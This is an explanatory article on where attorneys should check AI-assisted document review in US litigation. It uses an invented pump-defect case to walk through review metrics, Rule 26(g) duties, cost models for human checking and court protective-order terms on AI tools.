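# Where attorneys should check AI-assisted document review in litigation

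## How document review works and what a judgment point is

Document review is the part of a lawsuit in which one side goes through its own records and decides, for each document, whether to hand it to the other side, withhold it or black out part of it. In US federal courts the work starts when an opponent serves a request under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Most of the records are emails, chat messages and office files, and a large company may hold millions of them. Review is also where most of the money goes. A 2012 survey from the RAND Corporation put it at roughly 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents, a figure that Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, cite in explaining why artificial intelligence entered litigation at this step first. (Three of the five authors work at Relativity, which sells review software.)

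Software now makes many of the first decisions about which documents qualify. Attorneys are still responsible for the result, but rereading everything the software has processed would eliminate the savings, so they have to choose what to check. A judgment point is a decision in the review that an attorney makes or checks instead of leaving it to software. The following invented case shows where these decisions come up.

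### One case from request to production

Suppose the city of Marlow buys forty pumps from a manufacturer, Kestrel, and the pumps leak. The city sues in federal court and claims that Kestrel knew the shaft seal was defective. It asks Kestrel for all documents concerning failures of that seal between 2019 and 2023.

Kestrel's attorneys first have to decide what the request covers. If a worn seal makes a pump noisy before it leaks, for example, they have to decide whether a customer's complaint about noise falls within the request. A document that falls within the request is called responsive, and someone has to define what counts as responsive before any person or program can apply the definition. The attorneys work out some of this with the other side. Rule 26(f) requires the parties to confer early and draw up a discovery plan, which covers electronic records, the form in which each side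 will produce them, and how to handle claims of privilege.

The next step is collection, in which the attorneys choose the employees and computer systems to search, and Kestrel's IT staff copy the files. Suppose they collect 600,000 documents from 22 people. If a field engineer kept his photographs of failed seals on a phone that nobody asked about, those photographs never enter the review, and no test of the software will find them.

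In culling, software removes duplicates, drops files from outside the five years and keeps only documents that contain search terms the attorneys wrote. This leaves 100,000 documents, and nobody read the 500,000 that the software removed. Lawyers have trusted this step too much. Ahmadia and colleagues recount a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which experienced practitioners who knew their document collection well believed that their keyword searches were finding at least 75% of the responsive documents, when the searches were finding about 20%.

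Relevance review then sorts the remaining 100,000 documents into responsive and not responsive. According to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding AI evidence metrics*, junior reviewers made these first calls in the paper era, while more experienced attorneys handled privilege and quality control. Many teams still divide the work that way. A first-pass reviewer, often a contract attorney hired for the project, codes each document, and someone more senior re-reads a share of the coding. *AI and the evolution of document review and production* (McQuillen and McCann, 2026) gives a rate of 40 to 70 documents an hour for human reviewers. At that rate, one person would need about 1,400 to 2,500 hours to review Kestrel's documents. Software has taken over more of relevance review than of any other step.

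Some of the responsive documents will be privileged. For example, an engineer may have asked Kestrel's in-house lawyer whether the company had to warn customers about the seal. Software can flag messages that contain a lawyer's name, but an attorney normally decides whether the privilege applies, because the client may lose it if a privileged document is disclosed by accident. When Kestrel withholds a document as privileged, Rule 26(b)(5) requires it to claim the privilege expressly and describe the document well enough for the city to assess the claim.

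What remains is the production, the set of documents that goes to the city. An attorney approves it and signs the written response.

### How the software sorts documents

Technology-assisted review, or TAR, is the general name for software that predicts how documents should be coded. An older form learns once, a newer form keeps learning, and a recent form works from written instructions.

TAR 1 is trained once, before it scores the collection. People code a training set, and the program identifies which features of the language are associated with a "responsive" decision. People also code a separate random sample, the control set, which is never used for training. Comparing the program's predictions with the human coding of the control set shows how well it has learned. If the match is poor, people code more training documents and repeat the comparison. Once the match is good enough, the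 model stops changing and scores the whole collection. Someone sets a cut-off score, and reviewers read only the documents above it.

A small amount of human coding therefore has a large effect in TAR 1. Ahmadia and colleagues assign the coding of both the training set and the control set to subject-matter experts, the attorneys whose reading of the case everyone else follows. If Kestrel's expert codes noise complaints as not responsive in the training set, the program will tend to rank noise complaints below the cut-off throughout the collection. The control set will not expose the error, because the same expert coded it with the same understanding.

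In TAR 2, also called continuous active learning (CAL), the model retrains as reviewers code documents, so there is no separate training stage. Reviewers next see the documents the model ranks as most likely to be responsive. McQuillen and McCann, of the Australian law firm MinterEllison, describe starting with 500 to 1,000 coded documents. The team continues until responsive documents become rare in the queue, then reads a sample of the unreviewed documents to estimate how many responsive ones it missed. McQuillen and McCann report that this method often spares reviewers from reading 20% to 40% of the documents.

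Here every reviewer also trains the model. Inconsistent coding degrades the ranking, so McQuillen and McCann want senior people who know the case to do the training. A person also decides when to stop the review, which is difficult because the yield can fall even if the model has missed relevant documents. If the model ranks a type of document low from the beginning, those documents never reach the front of the queue, and no reviewer corrects the model. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend sampling the low-ranked documents from time to time.

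In generative AI review, a large language model classifies each document using a written prompt. The attorneys describe what counts as responsive, much as they would in a manual for human reviewers. They try the prompt on a small, varied set of documents, read the model's answers and explanations, and revise the prompt where the answers are wrong. Before the full run, qualified reviewers code a random sample without seeing the model's answers, and the team compares the two sets of results. Ahmadia and colleagues consider about 1,000 documents usually enough for this sample, provided that responsive documents are not too scarce. They treat the procedure as TAR 1 with a different kind of model. The two are closely similar, since in both people define the target, test the model against their own coding, and then run a fixed model on the remaining documents. In generative AI review, however,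 the definition is written out in about a page of prose. A vague sentence about noise complaints affects every document to which it applies, but an attorney can find the sentence and fix it.

With any of these methods, the team must also decide whether a person checks the documents the software selects. In filtered review, reviewers read each selected document before the team produces it. Nobody checks the documents the software excludes, so the errors that remain are mostly missed documents. In unfiltered review, the team produces the selected documents without this check, so it can also produce documents it should have withheld.

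Practitioners disagree about how far generative AI should decide which documents are produced. McQuillen and McCann call CAL the gold standard where a court or regulator must approve the method. They note that generative AI lacks a comparable record in the courts, although their own firm, which sells the service, has used it on matters since 2024. They require human review of privilege decisions and key documents, with senior lawyers deciding borderline cases. *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (LegalTech News, January 2026) carried a forecast by practitioners that generative AI would spread to privilege screening, quality control and deposition preparation that year, while human judgment would remain central to responsiveness calls for outgoing productions. Ahmadia and colleagues are more permissive, arguing that the choice of technology matters little as long as the team measures how well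 the review performed.

### The four measures

Measuring performance means comparing the software's calls with the right answers. Suppose someone later read all 100,000 of Kestrel's documents and decided which were responsive. The comparison might look like this.

| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marked responsive | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Software marked not responsive (the null set) | 2,000 | 86,000 | 88,000 |
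| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

*Recall*, the figure the city cares about, is the share of all responsive documents that the review found. Here it is 8,000 of 10,000, or 80%.

*Precision* is the share of documents marked responsive that are responsive, here 8,000 of 12,000, or 67%. In a filtered review, low precision costs Kestrel money because people must read the 4,000 nonresponsive documents. In an unfiltered review, Kestrel sends the city those 4,000 documents, which the city had no claim to.

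*Richness* is the share of the whole collection that is responsive. If 10,000 of 100,000 documents are responsive, richness is 10%. It does not measure how well anyone reviewed the documents.

*Elusion* is the share of the null set that is responsive after all: 2,000 of 88,000, or 2.3%.

Elusion invites a particular mistake. An attorney who hears that only 2.3% of the discarded documents were responsive may conclude that the review found 97.7% of them, when in fact it missed one in five. The two percentages have different denominators, and the null set is usually enormous. The relation between them is

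recall = 1 − (elusion × size of null set) ÷ (richness × size of collection)

With Kestrel's figures, recall is 1 − 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 80%. If the collection had held only 3,000 responsive documents, the same elusion over the same null set would mean a recall of 33%. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with a million documents, 10% richness and a null set of 900,000, where an elusion of 5% corresponds to a recall of 55%.

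Recall and precision trade off because the software ranks documents imperfectly. Almost everything near the top of the ranking is responsive, but responsive documents become less common further down. Suppose Kestrel's attorneys accept only the top 5,000 documents, of which 4,500 are responsive. Precision rises to 90%, but recall falls to 45%. If they instead accept the top 30,000, of which 9,500 are responsive, recall reaches 95%, but precision drops to 32% and the reviewers get more than 20,000 nonresponsive documents. A better model or a clearer prompt can improve both recall and precision. For a given ranking, though, moving the cut-off to find more responsive documents generally means accepting more nonresponsive ones. How many extra nonresponsive documents to accept to avoid missing a responsive one depends on the lawsuit, and no program can determine that from the documents alone.

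The table excludes documents removed during culling. If the search terms had thrown out a further 6,000 responsive documents, the review would have found only half of the responsive documents Kestrel collected (8,000 of 16,000), but the table would still show 80% recall. In a real case, nobody has the correct answer for every document either. Attorneys estimate the figures from random samples, with a margin of error, and "responsive" in the column heading means that a person judged the document responsive.

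*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review* (Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, 2026) compared human reviewers' coding of 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal matter with the coding produced by Relativity's generative AI tool, aiR for Review. For relevance, the tool's recall was 89% and its precision was 85%. Results were more mixed when it assigned documents to particular issues in the case, and often depended on the nuances of the issue. The relevance figures are good, but they measure agreement with human coding on one matter. If the reviewers coded a document wrongly, a correct answer from the tool would count as an error.

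### The signature

Kestrel's attorneys owe these checks to the court as well as to their client. Under Rule 26(g) (U.S. Code, 2011), at least one attorney of record must sign every response to a discovery request in the attorney's own name. (A party without a lawyer signs personally.) The signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, information and belief "formed after a reasonable inquiry", the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. Whether it is unreasonable or unduly burdensome depends on the needs of the case, prior discovery, the amount at stake and the importance of the issues.

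The standard for a production under Rule 26(g) is reasonableness. The signer certifies that the initial disclosures, the basic information each party must volunteer without a request, are "complete and correct", but the rule does not use those words for responses to requests. The official committee note, as quoted in Carlton Fields' *The Role of Rule 26(g) in E-Discovery*, describes the signature as certifying a reasonable effort to assure that the client has provided the responsive documents available to it. Courts read the duty similarly. In a 2014 decision that Ahmadia and colleagues quote, a federal court in New York wrote of a very large production that "no one could or should expect perfection from this process". The standard also sets no fixed number. In 2024, a California federal court ordered Uber to disclose its recall and richness but declined to specify a percentage for either.

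A reasonable inquiry still requires some action by the attorney. In *Venator v. Interstate Res., Inc.* (2016), a federal court in Georgia found that defense counsel had violated Rule 26(g) twice. Counsel had passed the other side's requests to the client's human resources manager, who searched alone and inadequately. They did not supervise the search, involve the IT department, or follow up afterward. The court observed that a non-lawyer will typically need more guidance than the requests alone. The failure did not involve review software, but an attorney who pasted the requests into a program and produced whatever it returned would be open to much the same criticism. An attorney who signs in reliance on a search by another person or by software has to give proper instructions and then check the result.

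If a certification violates Rule 26(g) without substantial justification, the court must sanction the signer, the client or both, and the sanction may include paying the other side's attorney's fees. The rule does not require the signer to read every document. It also does not list the decisions the signer must check, so the legal team has to determine them.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "judgment points", in this sense, goes back at least to a trade magazine column, Enterprise AI World's *The Law’s Human Guardrails in the AI Era*, which was online by early June 2025. The column describes "a major litigation team" that brought in AI for document review and found that success depended on identifying the specific moments when human oversight was essential. The team built in pause points, where work stopped so that attorneys could apply their judgment to difficult cases or novel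 situations, rather than letting the software classify everything automatically.

The column therefore advises legal teams to map the decisions where human review adds the most value. In high-risk areas, two people should verify the AI's recommendations, a practice the column calls a "four-eyes" protocol. The workflow should automatically send novel or complex issues to senior attorneys. The column also recommends tracking when attorneys change the AI's recommendations and discussing those disagreements at regular meetings.

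This is a sensible way to think about the problem, and it suits Rule 26(g), which leaves the choice of checks to the attorney. But it carries almost no weight as evidence, because the column doesn't name the litigation team or its software, or state how many documents were involved, how often the work paused or how many decisions the attorneys changed. Its other examples (a senior partner called Gavin, a public defender's office) are just as hard to trace. The advice also doesn't cover the hard part, defining "novel". A workflow can escalate novel documents only after somebody has turned the word into a condition that a reviewer or a program can apply, such as a language other than English or a sender whom nobody on the team recognizes.

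Most importantly, the column gives no error rates, and its recommended log of attorney changes would not supply them. Suppose Kestrel's attorneys check every document that the software marked responsive. At best, their log would show 4,000 overturns, which are human decisions that change the software's call. It would not cover the 2,000 responsive documents in the null set, which no attorney opened. An overturn also doesn't prove that the software was wrong, since attorneys misjudge documents too. To learn whether a pause or a second reader reduces errors, someone has to count errors with and without it, using answers that came from neither the software nor the checking attorney. Enterprise AI World reports no such count, so the evidence for where attorneys should look has to come from elsewhere.

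## Working out where attorney time prevents the most harm

To place its judgment points, a legal team needs to list the decisions in its review and estimate the consequences of getting each one wrong. Enterprise AI World suggests a risk matrix that rates each AI application by its potential harm to the client, but that is too coarse for document review. The team has to rate each decision separately, because a single application covers both wording a prompt that is applied to 100,000 documents and redacting one line.

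### Listing and scoring the decisions

The team follows the documents through the review and writes down every point at which a person or a program settles something. For each decision it then estimates how many documents one error would touch, how likely an error is, what it would cost, whether the team could undo it, and whether a later check would catch it. These estimates multiply:

expected harm = chance of an error × documents touched × cost per document × chance that nobody corrects it in time

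A very likely error can therefore be harmless if someone is certain to correct it next week. The list for Kestrel, the pump manufacturer, might look like the one below. The ratings are illustrative and would differ in another case.

| Decision | Documents one error touches | Likelihood | Cost | Can the team undo it? | Would a later check catch it? | Senior time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting data to the tool | Up to 600,000 | Low | High | Not once confidential files have leaked | Rarely | High |
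| Culling | Up to 500,000 | High | High | Yes, before production | No, unless someone samples the removed files | High |
| Defining relevance | Every document of the type in question | Medium | High | Yes, by re-running the review | No, if the checkers use the same definition | High |
| Writing the prompt or coding the training set | Every document of the type in question | Medium | High | Yes, cheaply before the full run | Partly, in a test sample | High |
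| First-pass call | 1 | Medium | Usually low | Yes, before production | Sometimes | Low |
| Borderline document | 1, or more if others copy the ruling | High | Varies | Yes, before production | Seldom, since checkers disagree too | Medium |
| Issue tag | 1 | High | Low | Yes | Yes, when attorneys prepare the case | Low |
| Privilege | 1, or a whole email thread | Medium | High | Only partly, after production | Not after release | High |
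| Redaction | 1 | Low | High | Only partly, after production | Only if someone opens the final copy | Medium |
| Stopping, or setting the cut-off | Up to 88,000 | Medium | High | Yes, by resuming | Yes, in a sample of the null set | Medium |
| Release | The whole production | Low | High | Only partly | No | High |

Culling scores badly because nobody reads the documents it removes. Issue tags score well even though software gets them wrong fairly often, because they mostly serve Kestrel's own preparation and its attorneys will come across the mistakes when they use the tags.

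The upper rows resemble the division of labor that the consulting firm BDO describes. According to Gold, in *Responsible AI in e-Discovery*, attorneys there set the relevance criteria and the privilege logic, and decide when a prompt is ready for use at scale, while project managers help with its technical wording. Gold also wants attorneys to know how the tool handles files it can't properly read, such as those with no text or far too much of it, which is a question about admission. (BDO sells these services together with Relativity, and Gold offers no data on errors.)

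Each row also needs a named person responsible for it. In *When tools aren't enough*, Butler (2026) traces most disputes that reach a judge to preventable gaps, such as having nobody assigned to catch errors before production. She doesn't count the disputes to support "most," but naming someone takes almost no effort.

The table identifies the decisions where an error would cause harm, but having an attorney check those decisions may not reduce the errors, because attorneys make mistakes too.

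### When a second look reduces errors

Suppose software makes the wrong call on a share *e* of the documents, and a reviewer then checks every call. The reviewer corrects a wrong call with chance *c*, and spoils a right one with chance *b*. Two kinds of error remain: wrong calls that the reviewer left alone, and right calls that the reviewer changed. Together they make up

error rate after checking = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)b

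The check helps only if this is smaller than *e*. Subtracting *e* from both sides and collecting terms gives b < e(b + c), so the condition is

e > b ÷ (b + c)

Suppose a reviewer corrects 70% of the software's wrong calls and changes 5% of the right ones to wrong. The break-even error rate is then 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or 6.7%. If the software is wrong on 10% of the documents, checking lowers the error rate to 7.5%. If it is wrong on 3%, checking raises the rate to 5.75%, because an equally careful reviewer has fewer wrong calls to fix and more right ones to spoil.

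Kestrel's software was wrong on 6,000 of 100,000 documents, just under the break-even point. But the errors are unevenly spread, so with the same reviewer, the result depends on which documents the team checks.

| Documents checked | Errors before | Wrong calls left alone | Right calls spoiled | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12,000 marked responsive | 4,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 1,600 |
| The 88,000 in the null set | 2,000 | 600 | 4,300 | 4,900 |
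| All 100,000 | 6,000 | 1,800 | 4,700 | 6,500 |

Re-checking everything would take about eight times as much reading as checking only the selected documents, and would leave Kestrel with more errors than it started with. These rates are invented. Real reviewers may do better or worse, and their rates would have to be measured. But unless *b* is close to zero, re-checking everything will do harm once the software is accurate enough.

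Targeted checking avoids this only if the team can find the documents where errors are concentrated. A random 10,000 of Kestrel's documents would have about the same 6% error rate as the whole set. The team can use the software's confidence scores to look for documents with more errors, but it has to test the scores against human coding first, because a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the call is right nine times in ten.

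A rough calculation also favors using senior attorneys early. Suppose 400 of Kestrel's documents are complaints about noise, and there is a one-in-five chance that the definition of relevance misclassifies them, for an expected 80 errors. If a senior attorney could halve that chance by spending an hour reading some of the complaints and rewriting the definition, the hour would prevent 40 errors on average. The attorney could instead use the hour to re-read about 50 first-pass calls. At a 10% error rate, that would correct 3.5 wrong calls and spoil 2.25 right ones, for a net gain of 1.25. These figures are made up, but they would have to be off by a factor of about 30 for re-reading to be the better use of the hour.

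### Pricing the errors

So far every error has counted the same. In the null set the software's errors are responsive documents it missed, while the reviewer's new errors are nonresponsive documents that would now go to the city. Kestrel may care much more about one than the other, and it also has to pay for the reading. A check of one document is worthwhile if

e × c × (cost of the software's error) > (1 − e) × b × (cost of the reviewer's error) + cost of reading

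Attorneys can approximate some of these costs. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* (Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, 2017) uses a reading cost of $5 a document for privilege review. It suggests estimating the cost of an error by starting from the settlement the error might force. If disclosing one privileged document carries a 2% chance of forcing a $100,000 settlement, the disclosure costs $2,000 on average.

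*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) gives a fuller set of prices from three senior e-discovery specialists, two of them lawyers. Each specialist thought of a real case and priced the possible mistakes in it.

| | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Specialist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a document for relevance | $1 | $1 | $1 |
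| Reading a document for privilege | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Producing a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Claiming privilege over a document the other side should get | $150 | $10 | $1 |
| Withholding a responsive, unprivileged document as nonresponsive | $15 | $8 | $1 |
| Producing a nonresponsive document | $5 | $0.03 | $0.10 |

The prices that specialists put on a wrong privilege claim differ by a factor of 150. The specialists had different cases in mind, so they may not disagree, but the range is too wide to set one standard price list for all cases.

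Leaving privilege aside for now, reading Kestrel's null set would be a poor use of money at any of these three sets of prices. Reading all 88,000 documents would recover 1,400 responsive ones and wrongly add 4,300 others. At Specialist 1's prices for reading and for an extra document, this is worthwhile only if a missed document costs more than about $78, and Specialist 1 put that cost at $15. At the other two sets of prices, the threshold is about $63, and the estimates are $8 and $1.

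Reading the 12,000 selected documents makes the review more accurate but leaves Kestrel $4,000 worse off at Specialist 1's prices. It corrects 2,800 wrong calls and spoils 400 correct ones, for a net reduction of 2,400 errors. The corrections are worth $14,000, but the spoiled calls cost $6,000 and the reading costs $12,000.

The calculation is different for privilege. If the reader catches every privileged document, a $5 reading is worth its cost when the chance that the software would release a privileged document exceeds 0.8% at Specialist 1's price, 5% at Specialist 2's and 0.5% at Specialist 3's. Many documents sent or copied to Kestrel's in-house lawyer would exceed any of these thresholds, but few of the maintenance logs would.

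### Published models for allocating the reading

The 2017 paper turns this comparison into a procedure. For each document, the software multiplies the probability of each kind of mistake by its cost. The team sorts the documents by the result, highest first, and reads until the expected cost of a mistake falls below the cost of reading. In Oard and colleagues' example, six documents cost $5 each to read. A person reads the four with expected error costs of $50, $32, $11 and $6, and the two at $4 and $1 are left to the software.

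Oard and colleagues also work out when a team should read everything or nothing. They further assume that each disclosed privileged document carries a 0.05% chance of forcing a bad settlement, and that wrongly withholding 20% too many documents would put the whole privilege claim at risk. Under these assumptions, the team should read every document if $125,000 is at stake and 10,000 documents are privileged, and none if $3,000 is at stake and 5,000 are privileged. Between these extremes, the answer depends on the document. The basic version of the model assumes that human reviewers make no mistakes, but a second version assigns their mistakes the same costs as the software's. In that version, the team reviews documents in order of how much a human decision would save, starting with the largest saving, and stops when the saving reaches zero. This rule is another form of the inequality above,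 with the reviewer's overall error rate in place of *b* and *c*.

The 2018 paper extends the approach to both relevance and privilege, in a method called MINECORE. One program estimates the probability that a document is responsive, and another estimates the probability that it is privileged. MINECORE then chooses to produce the document, list it as privileged or withhold it as nonresponsive, whichever has the lowest expected cost. Junior reviewers read a document for relevance only where the expected saving exceeds the $1 cost of reading it. MINECORE updates the probabilities with their decisions, and senior lawyers then read a document for privilege only where the expected saving exceeds $5, whether or not a junior reviewer has read it.

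Oard and colleagues tested MINECORE in simulation because they knew of no public collection that lawyers had coded for both relevance and privilege. They used 199,328 Reuters news stories and 120 pairs of news topics. One topic in each pair represented "responsive" and the other "privileged". At Specialist 1's prices, MINECORE had a median total cost of $73,000, compared with $94,000 for full automation and $248,000 for reading everything. Reviewers read at most 9.5% of the documents for relevance and 4% for privilege. At Specialist 2's prices, full automation cost only 2% more than MINECORE. At Specialist 3's prices, MINECORE involved no human reading.

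This is useful evidence that selective reading can beat both extremes, but weak evidence of how much a law firm would save. News topics are a poor substitute for privilege, which depends on who wrote to whom and why. The simulated reviewers never made a mistake, so *b* was zero, *c* was 100%, and a check could never add errors. A US patent application also covers the method. In *Improved risk minimization algorithms for technology-assisted review*, Molinari, Esuli and Sebastiani (2023) wrote that they knew of no other TAR method that explicitly modeled both the cost of reading and the cost of mistakes. They tried to improve the probabilities MINECORE starts from, but still assumed that reviewers make no mistakes.

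Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, use a different model to address how much senior time should go into training the software. They note that firms sometimes assign this training to senior attorneys, and cite rates of up to $1,000 an hour for them and perhaps $40 for contract reviewers. At 50 documents an hour, those rates come to $20 and $0.80 a document. The model compares continuous active learning with a review in which higher-paid reviewers train the software for a while and lower-paid ones read the documents it selects.

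Suppose training costs ten times as much per document as ordinary review, and the expensive reviewers code in batches of 200. Another training batch is worthwhile only if it improves the software enough to save the cheaper reviewers from reading 2,000 documents. Early batches may do that, but each later one improves the software less, so at some point the expensive reviewers should hand over to the cheaper ones. In simulations on news stories and a governor's emails, with a target of 80% recall, handing over at the best moment cut costs by an average of 36% to 47%, depending on the collection. The advantage disappeared when all review cost the same per document. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) also found continuous review cheapest in an example with equal costs.

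The savings are an upper limit because Yang and colleagues picked the best moment with hindsight. Their simulations also took every label from the existing coding, so a senior attorney's label was as good as a contract reviewer's. The work therefore supports limiting senior time in training, but it doesn't show whether senior coding produces better software, which is the usual reason for paying for it.

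### Estimating the rates from a pilot

The team can measure *e*, *b* and *c* on a sample before it commits to a checking plan:

1. Draw documents at random from both the selected documents and the null set, and record the software's calls.
2. Have the reviewers who would do the checking check these calls at their normal speed.
3. Have subject-matter experts decide the right answer for every document in the sample, without seeing the software's call or the reviewer's.
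4. Count. The share of the software's calls that were wrong is *e*. The share of those wrong calls that the reviewers corrected is *c*, and the share of the right calls that they changed is *b*.

The documents that reviewers coded during continuous active learning are unsuitable as the sample because the software chose them. Molinari and colleagues point out that such documents can differ systematically from the remaining documents.

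Suppose Kestrel draws 1,000 documents at random from the full 100,000. The software is wrong on 60 of them (6%). The reviewers correct 42 of those errors (70%), but they also change 47 of the software's 940 correct calls (5%). Their log would show 89 overturns, more than half of which made the coding worse. An attorney who counted every overturn as a software error would overestimate the software's errors by about half.

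The estimate of *c* rests on only 60 documents, so its margin of error at 95% confidence is about 12 percentage points either way. The margin for *b* is about 1.4 points. At the extremes of both estimates, the break-even error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to about 10%, so we can't tell from the sample whether checking all 100,000 documents would help. But we can still decide which group to check. The software is wrong on a third of the selected documents, which is far above that range, and on 2.3% of the null set, which is below it. A precise estimate matters only for groups of documents with error rates near the break-even.

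The team can find such groups by sampling decisions at different confidence levels. Oard and colleagues propose reading a few of the software's high-, medium- and low-confidence decisions, measuring the error rate in each band and interpolating between them. The sample from each band must contain enough errors to estimate *c*. A random 500 documents from Kestrel's null set would contain about 11 errors, too few to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one, so the team would have to pool bands or draw a larger sample.

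The rates can also change after the pilot. Reviewers leave, and their replacements may be better or worse. Oard and colleagues cite a finding by Adam Roegiest and Gordon Cormack that reviewers judge the same document differently when responsive documents are common in the surrounding set than when they are rare. A reviewer who did well on a mixed sample may therefore judge documents differently after a week of reviewing the null set.

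### Guessed costs and disputed answers

Nobody observes most of the costs in these models. A settlement has many causes, and few attorneys could say what one missed document contributed. The team should therefore rerun the calculation with different guesses and see whether the plan changes. Kestrel's decision not to reread its null set was the same under all three sets of prices, so it doesn't depend on which set is right. If the plan does change, Oard and colleagues suggest considering whether it would be worse to discover that the team had read too much or too little, and they sympathize with reading somewhat further than the model requires.

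Adding up a price for each document is a more serious simplification. The 2018 paper acknowledges that a court may forgive isolated errors and punish an excessive rate, and Molinari and colleagues say the assumption is probably a limitation. The court may find Kestrel's review reasonable if it misses 2,000 responsive documents scattered through its files, but the city will have a much better argument if Kestrel misses only 200 and they are the test laboratory's entire correspondence about the seal. An average price also understates the importance of a single memo that decides the case. The team should therefore look at which documents a process misses as well as how many.

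Minimizing expected cost can also conflict with an attorney's duties. Oard and colleagues consider a responsive document with a 30% chance of being privileged. At Specialist 1's prices, producing it has an expected cost of $180 (30% of $600), and claiming privilege has an expected cost of $105 (70% of $150). The cheaper option is therefore to claim a privilege that probably doesn't exist, which an attorney would struggle to reconcile with the certification under Rule 26(g). Having a lawyer read the document, which costs $5 at the same prices, could avoid this conflict.

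The formulas also assume that every document has a right answer. Suppose two equally good experts would disagree about 5% of Kestrel's documents. If one supplies the answers in the pilot and the other does the checking, even a careful checker will appear to spoil right calls at a rate of up to about 5%, and the break-even will look higher than it should. If both experts code the sample independently and the team counts the disputed documents separately, this disagreement stays out of *b*. The team also learns what the experts disagree about. If the disputed documents are mostly noise complaints, more checking won't help, because nobody has decided whether a noisy pump counts as a failing seal.

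## Decisions attorneys make before the software runs

Four of the six decisions on Kestrel's list that need the most time from senior attorneys come before the software classifies any documents. Attorneys approve the data for use in the tool, narrow the collection, define relevance and write the prompt. A mistake in any of these steps limits what the later ones can achieve.

### Whether the documents may go into the tool

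Review software usually runs on a vendor's servers, and a generative tool may also send each document to whoever hosts the language model. Loading the documents therefore discloses them. The first pause point is before loading, and nobody should proceed until an attorney has confirmed that the client, the law and any court order allow the disclosure.

Kestrel can mostly decide for itself whether to upload its own files to an AI tool. National Law Review's *Court Evaluates AI-Related Provisions in Discovery Protective Orders* summarizes a Colorado ruling that depended on the difference between a party accepting the risk of uploading its own files and taking that risk with an opponent's confidential data. But Kestrel's files may include documents that a supplier handed over in an earlier lawsuit, under an order limiting their use to that lawsuit. Kestrel will also receive the city's documents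 and want to search them with the same tool.

Documents like these usually come under a protective order, a court order that limits what each side may do with the material it receives. Bush (2026), in *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, counted at least five federal district courts that had issued or analyzed terms on generative AI between 2025 and early 2026. The terms differ a good deal, as three cases from 2026 show: *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado; *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, from the District of Kansas; and *Airbnb v. Tillman*, also from Kansas, which Robinson (2026) reports on in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*.

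| | *Morgan* | *Jeffries* | *Airbnb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Confidential information | Everything produced in discovery | Confidential information |
| What the user must do first | Secure the protections by contract and keep written proof | Notify the other parties and let them object | Certify the safeguards in writing |
| Training on the material | The provider's contract must forbid it | Only in a tool used exclusively for the case | Not among the listed safeguards |
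| Deletion | On request | At the end of the case | At the end of the case |

Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer, had apparently put its confidential documents into an AI tool. The court ordered him to name the tool within ten days so that the employer could judge whether the documents were at risk. The court also wrote the clause in the table, which it acknowledged would rule out most free or cheap AI tools. Under the clause, the provider may pass documents to another company only if the service depends on it, and that company must accept equally strict duties. A law firm with a paid review platform can probably meet these terms, but it needs to see the vendor's contract with the language model's host as well as its own contract with the vendor.

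Read literally, the *Morgan* clause could stop Kestrel from using continuous active learning on the city's confidential files, although the judge was mainly worried about public chatbots. The clause covers "analytical" tools as well as generative ones, and it requires a contract that bars the provider from using inputs to train or improve its model. Continuous active learning works by training on the documents. *Jeffries* avoids the problem by allowing training in a tool that serves only the one case, provided that the confidential material is destroyed afterward. A team that plans to use continuous active learning should ask for a similar exception.

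In *Jeffries*, people living near a chemical plant in Kansas City objected to limits on uploading documents to public AI tools when nobody had marked those documents confidential. They saw no extra harm in it because they were already free to post the documents on a website. The court disagreed, largely because nobody can effectively retrieve a document from a tool that learns from its inputs. That would matter to Kestrel if it accidentally produced a privileged email without a confidentiality mark. The court also expected parties who feared such uploads to produce less and redact more. However, it tied the result to the risks in that case, which involved a critical infrastructure industry and data privacy laws, and it noted that the residents had never directly answered the retrieval point. Other courts may decide differently.

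Alan Tillman, the defendant in *Airbnb*, also represented himself. He kept Airbnb's confidential files in a folder on his hard drive and gave an AI agent access to it through a Codex program tied to his ChatGPT account. He argued that he had uploaded nothing. According to Robinson, the magistrate judge held that giving the program access amounted to submitting the files, and that Tillman should have certified the safeguards first. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and made him pay the costs of briefing the sanctions motion, but refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman had also admitted that he couldn't vouch for what the provider kept in its backups, which is a problem for anyone who has to certify deletion. The lesson for Kestrel is to check both the review platform and every program that can open the folder where a paralegal saves the city's documents.

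Small differences in wording can change what a clause requires and whom it binds. The clause in *Airbnb* came from the form order in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders*, which requires a receiving party to "ensure" the safeguards. The parties had changed this to a duty to certify them in writing beforehand. The form binds only the receiving party, whereas the wording in *Morgan* is "no party", which might also cover a company's use of AI on its own confidential files.

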